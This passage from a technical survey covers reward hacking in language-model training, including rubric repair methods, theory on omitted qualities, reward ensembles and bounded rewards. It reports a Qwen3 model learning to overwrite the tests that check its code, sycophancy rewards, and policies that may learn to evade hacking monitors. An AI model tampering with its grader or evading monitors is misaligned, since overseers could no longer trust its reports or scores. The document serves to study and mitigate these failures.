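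The repaired rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of pairs, three percentage points more than those of *Chasing the Tail*. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote an answer to satisfy the rubric but did not deliberately include a defect. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

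Yang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts to train the three policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were win rates for the 7-billion-parameter policy that were not corrected for length, where *Chasing the Tail* led by less than half a point. With the correction, RubricArmor led on AlpacaEval by 33.6% to 31.9%.

Yang and colleagues fairly describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would train models on ordinary and repaired rubrics until a reference judge's score declined, and check whether the decline came later with the repaired rubrics.

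The condition for accepting a repair is also weak, because the flawed answer only has to lose credit on one criterion. All criteria have equal weight, so with five criteria the flawed answer can still earn 80% of the reward and score higher than an honest answer that misses two.

### Who checks the new criteria?

The methods make different demands on developers:

| Method | What it needs | Who writes the new criteria | Who checks them |
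|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | An existing rubric | Nobody | No check needed |
| OnlineRubrics | Eight comparisons per prompt at every step | o3-mini | Nobody; a second prompt merges duplicates |
| DR Tulu | Search results, and a model that reads all answers at every step | GPT-4.1 | Nobody; a program keeps criteria that separate the answers |
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviews them, and GPT-4.1-mini checks that the flawed answer loses points |

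None of the three methods that write criteria includes a human check. DR Tulu's program tests whether a criterion separates answers, but a criterion that rewards a false claim can separate them just as well as one that rewards a true claim. RubricArmor has the most thorough check, but the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so if it is wrong about the subject, all four roles could miss the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

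Changing the criteria during training also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average reward falls, the policy may have got worse or the criteria may have become stricter. Developers therefore need a fixed evaluation. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out prompts with human-written rubrics that did not change during training.

The timing of the changes affects how much people could realistically check. OnlineRubrics makes three passes through 1,500 prompts and adds about eight criteria per prompt on each pass. That produces roughly 36,000 criteria, and each one influences training as soon as o3-mini has written it. RubricArmor's 2,000 rubrics would contain about 9,000 criteria if they were as long as those in its benchmark tests. These rubrics are all finished before training starts, so experts could at least examine a sample and correct recurring mistakes beforehand.

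## Limits shared by all the methods: omitted qualities and tampering

Adding a criterion to a rubric usually brings the reward closer to what people want, but even a long rubric doesn't directly reward a policy for the qualities it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission must eventually do harm.

### An effort budget with one quality left out

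In this model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. An agent maximises a proxy whose only flaw is that it depends on just J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

Suppose a policy has 16 units of effort to divide among four qualities of an answer: correctness, completeness, clarity and candour about uncertainty. The score for each quality is log₂ of the effort spent on it, so doubling the effort adds one point. True quality is the sum of all four scores, but the reward leaves out candour:

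| Stage | Effort on each listed quality | Effort on candour | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Whole budget in use, divided equally | 4 | 4 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Less effort on candour | 5 | 1 | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| Very little effort on candour | 5.3 | 0.1 | 7.22 | 3.90 |
| Almost no effort on candour | 5.333 | 0.001 | 7.24 | −2.72 |

At first the policy uses idle effort, and the reward and true quality rise together. Once no effort is idle, it can raise the reward only by shifting effort away from candour. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by 0.03 points while true quality falls by more than 6.

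Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof relies on the same exchange. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, which increases the proxy. So if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

A second theorem shows when this must be harmful. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the agent eventually drives utility below any given level, however low. This holds whenever J is smaller than L, so replacing three criteria with thirty does not avoid the problem if the thirty still omit an attribute.

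The result depends heavily on the condition about how far an attribute can fall. If the score for candour could not go below 0, training in the example would end at 6.97, worse than the peak of 8 but much better than the starting 4.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. If several tasks compete for a worker's effort, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weaker bonus, or none, can be the better contract. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect skills that the tests don't cover.

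Imitation may be the closest equivalent of a fixed wage in language-model training. A policy that learns from good answers can pick up qualities the rubric omits along with those it lists. This might help explain why fine-tuning on selected answers preserved appropriateness much better than reinforcement learning did in the ProRubric experiments.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that specifying a reward perfectly, like writing a complete contract, is routinely impossible, and that designers should plan for the gaps. The parties to a contract can agree to renegotiate it, much as developers can update a rubric during training. The parties can also leave gaps for a better-informed third party to fill, which resembles implicit aggregation, where a judge weighs the whole answer.

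### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it is unhackable, because it never scores a plan higher for cleaning fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

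Even the first proxy can be hacked if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher, with a reward of 0.6 against 0, but its true reward is lower, at 0.6 against 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies that can act at random are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

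Language models sample their answers at random, so the result applies to them even when a reward ranks every individual answer correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives B scores 1 on both measures. A policy that gives C 30% of the time and A otherwise averages a proxy reward of 3 but a true value of 0.6.

However, the best policy under either reward is to give C every time, so optimising this hackable proxy could still lead to an excellent result. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open the question of when limited optimisation of a hackable proxy is safe.

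*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the starting one. In the effort example, the first cut to candour would not count, because true quality is still above 4, but the last two rows would.

### Which assumptions fit language models

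The assumption of shared resources fits some qualities well. Answers have a maximum length and readers have limited attention, so completeness competes with conciseness, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy. But other qualities can improve together. For example, a policy that learns to reason more soundly may write answers that are more accurate and easier to follow.

The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy can rise no further, but developers can stop training early or add a KL penalty. It assumes too that an omitted quality can fall very far, which is more plausible for advice on drug doses, where an error can be fatal, than for film recommendations, where a poor choice does little harm.

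Real rewards also differ from the model's proxy in how they measure quality. A judge makes mistakes even on listed criteria, which the theorem doesn't allow for. However, a reward model trained on people's overall preferences can improve on the theorem's proxy by responding to qualities that nobody listed. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. The results are best read as a warning about what long optimisation can do, since they don't predict when a particular policy will start to get worse.

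Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more encouraging result. If the proxy lists the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and the agent wastes nothing, then any increase in the proxy near the starting point also increases true utility. If the policy in the example began with 3 units of effort on each listed quality and 7 on candour, shifting effort to the listed qualities would raise true quality from 7.56 to 8, when all four qualities have 4 units each. Further shifts would lower it.

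At that point, someone has to change the list. Improvement can continue if the list is updated quickly enough relative to the speed of optimisation. This is a good theoretical argument for rubrics that change during training, but it assumes that whoever updates them knows which qualities matter most at each stage. In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, a language model makes that judgment.

### Tampering with the grader

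A more detailed reward offers no protection if the policy can change the recorded score. With a rubric, the grading program calculates the reward from verdicts on the criteria, but training uses whatever number the program stores. A policy that can edit the program, or the tests it runs, can make it store a perfect score regardless of the verdicts, however many criteria the rubric has.

Wang and colleagues treat rewriting tests and interfering with logs as a different class of exploit from fooling a judge. Skalse and colleagues consider tampering a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise it if its effects were visible. In practice, the penalty would have to come from a system that the agent cannot also alter.

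*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 study, documents tampering by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests that checked its work. In a similar setup described in *Steering RL Training*, a closely related post, the model learned to overwrite the testing function within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run and did so 79% of the time, though nobody had prompted or trained it to cheat.

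The researchers left this loophole open on purpose. Developers can close it by running a copy of the tests that the agent cannot reach. A chatbot cannot tamper with a judge that runs on another machine, although it can still write answers that mislead the judge.

### Penalties for detected hacking

If developers cannot find every loophole, they can try to detect hacking during training and penalise it. The ICLR study tested penalties for hacking attempts that a monitor flagged, both in the programming environment and in medical conversations where part of the reward favoured sycophancy. It also tested inoculation prompting, in which the model is told to exploit the loophole during training so that exploiting it does not teach the model to disobey instructions.

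The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Imperfect monitors and differences between training runs remained problems.

A short calculation shows why the monitor matters so much. Suppose a hack always earns 1 point and an honest attempt succeeds with probability q. The monitor flags a share d of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs p points. Honest attempts earn more on average only if

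p · (d − f) > 1 − q

If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 0.82. If the policy finds a hack that the monitor catches only 15% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 7. No penalty is large enough if the monitor flags honest attempts as often as hacks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies a similar exploit, compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning. All brought the hacking rate below 20%. Inoculation prompting worked faster than penalties, but it lowered the true reward early in training, which then only partly recovered. With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. Filtering hacks out of the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero, with a true reward of about 0.78.

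All these remedies required some information about the true reward or about which attempts were hacks. Penalizing attempts that a monitor flags in effect adds one more criterion, with the monitor as its judge, and a policy may learn to evade it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) warns of such evasion and studies how best to use monitors in three environments. The options include giving flagged attempts a negative reward or dropping them from training.

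*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a method for preventing hacking without detecting it. The method applies a KL penalty only to the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt. This is meant to preserve how the model represents the task while leaving it free to change its answers. Hacking rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

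### Ensembles of reward models

For learned rewards, another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time on summarisation and dialogue.

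An ensemble uses this disagreement to cancel out errors. If each model's errors have variance v and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of K scores has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

Five models with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance by 80%. With a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it by only 16%.

Summaries of Reddit posts selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and one built from five different pretrained models raised it to 90%. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate PaLM 2 judge also preferred the ensembles but found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

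Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that the ensembles missed because every member rewarded them. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

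Ensembles and structural changes should therefore complement each other. Averaging reduces errors that differ between reward models, while a method such as ODIN targets a bias towards length that they share. Ensembles also take more compute to run, but *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, including one model with several output heads and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several others.

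### Bounded rewards and a comparison with ODIN

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and limit how much a high score can add. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score of the policy's answer with that of a reference answer from the starting model:

PAR reward = σ(r − r_reference)

PAR's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the reward model's scores, that the policy's answer is better than a reference answer. Scoring 5 points above the reference already gives 0.993, and increasing that lead to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. PAR averages over ten reference answers by default, though one worked well.

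The team also ran a direct comparison with a structural change. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on UltraFeedback prompts using PPO with several kinds of reward. The table gives results after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to starting model | MT-Bench score |
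|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.1 |

ODIN's answers became four times as long as the starting model's despite its length correction, which is strong evidence that removing one spurious feature does not by itself keep training stable. The result is weaker evidence against ODIN in general, because a competing team ran the test with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.005). In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate.

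Simple rescaling did nearly as well as PAR, so much of PAR's benefit probably comes from keeping the reward within bounds. The log-sigmoid of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues limits rewards from above but not from below, which may be one reason it did worse here.

PAR also prevented collapse in PPO runs with a larger Gemma model and a Llama model, but Qwen3-4B-Base was stable without it. PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues argue that this is because large rewards destabilise the network PPO uses to predict rewards, which GRPO does not have. GRPO's normalisation may also undo some of the shaping by magnifying small differences again.

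Like the log-sigmoid, PAR cannot correct a single reward model's preference for a wrong answer. It also did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the timing of early stopping matters less.

Fu and colleagues note that developers could combine PAR with a better reward model, but their comparison did not include PAR applied to ODIN's quality score. Other combinations, such as the log-sigmoid with separate attribute scores and ProRubric with a small KL penalty, have had some success.

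*IR³* (2026) proposes combining the approaches more closely. Its method reconstructs the reward behind a trained policy and separates the features linked to hacking from the rest. Developers can then retrain the policy without those features, penalise them or limit their average contribution. This could correct several biases at once, but an exploit classified as a legitimate feature would still earn its reward.
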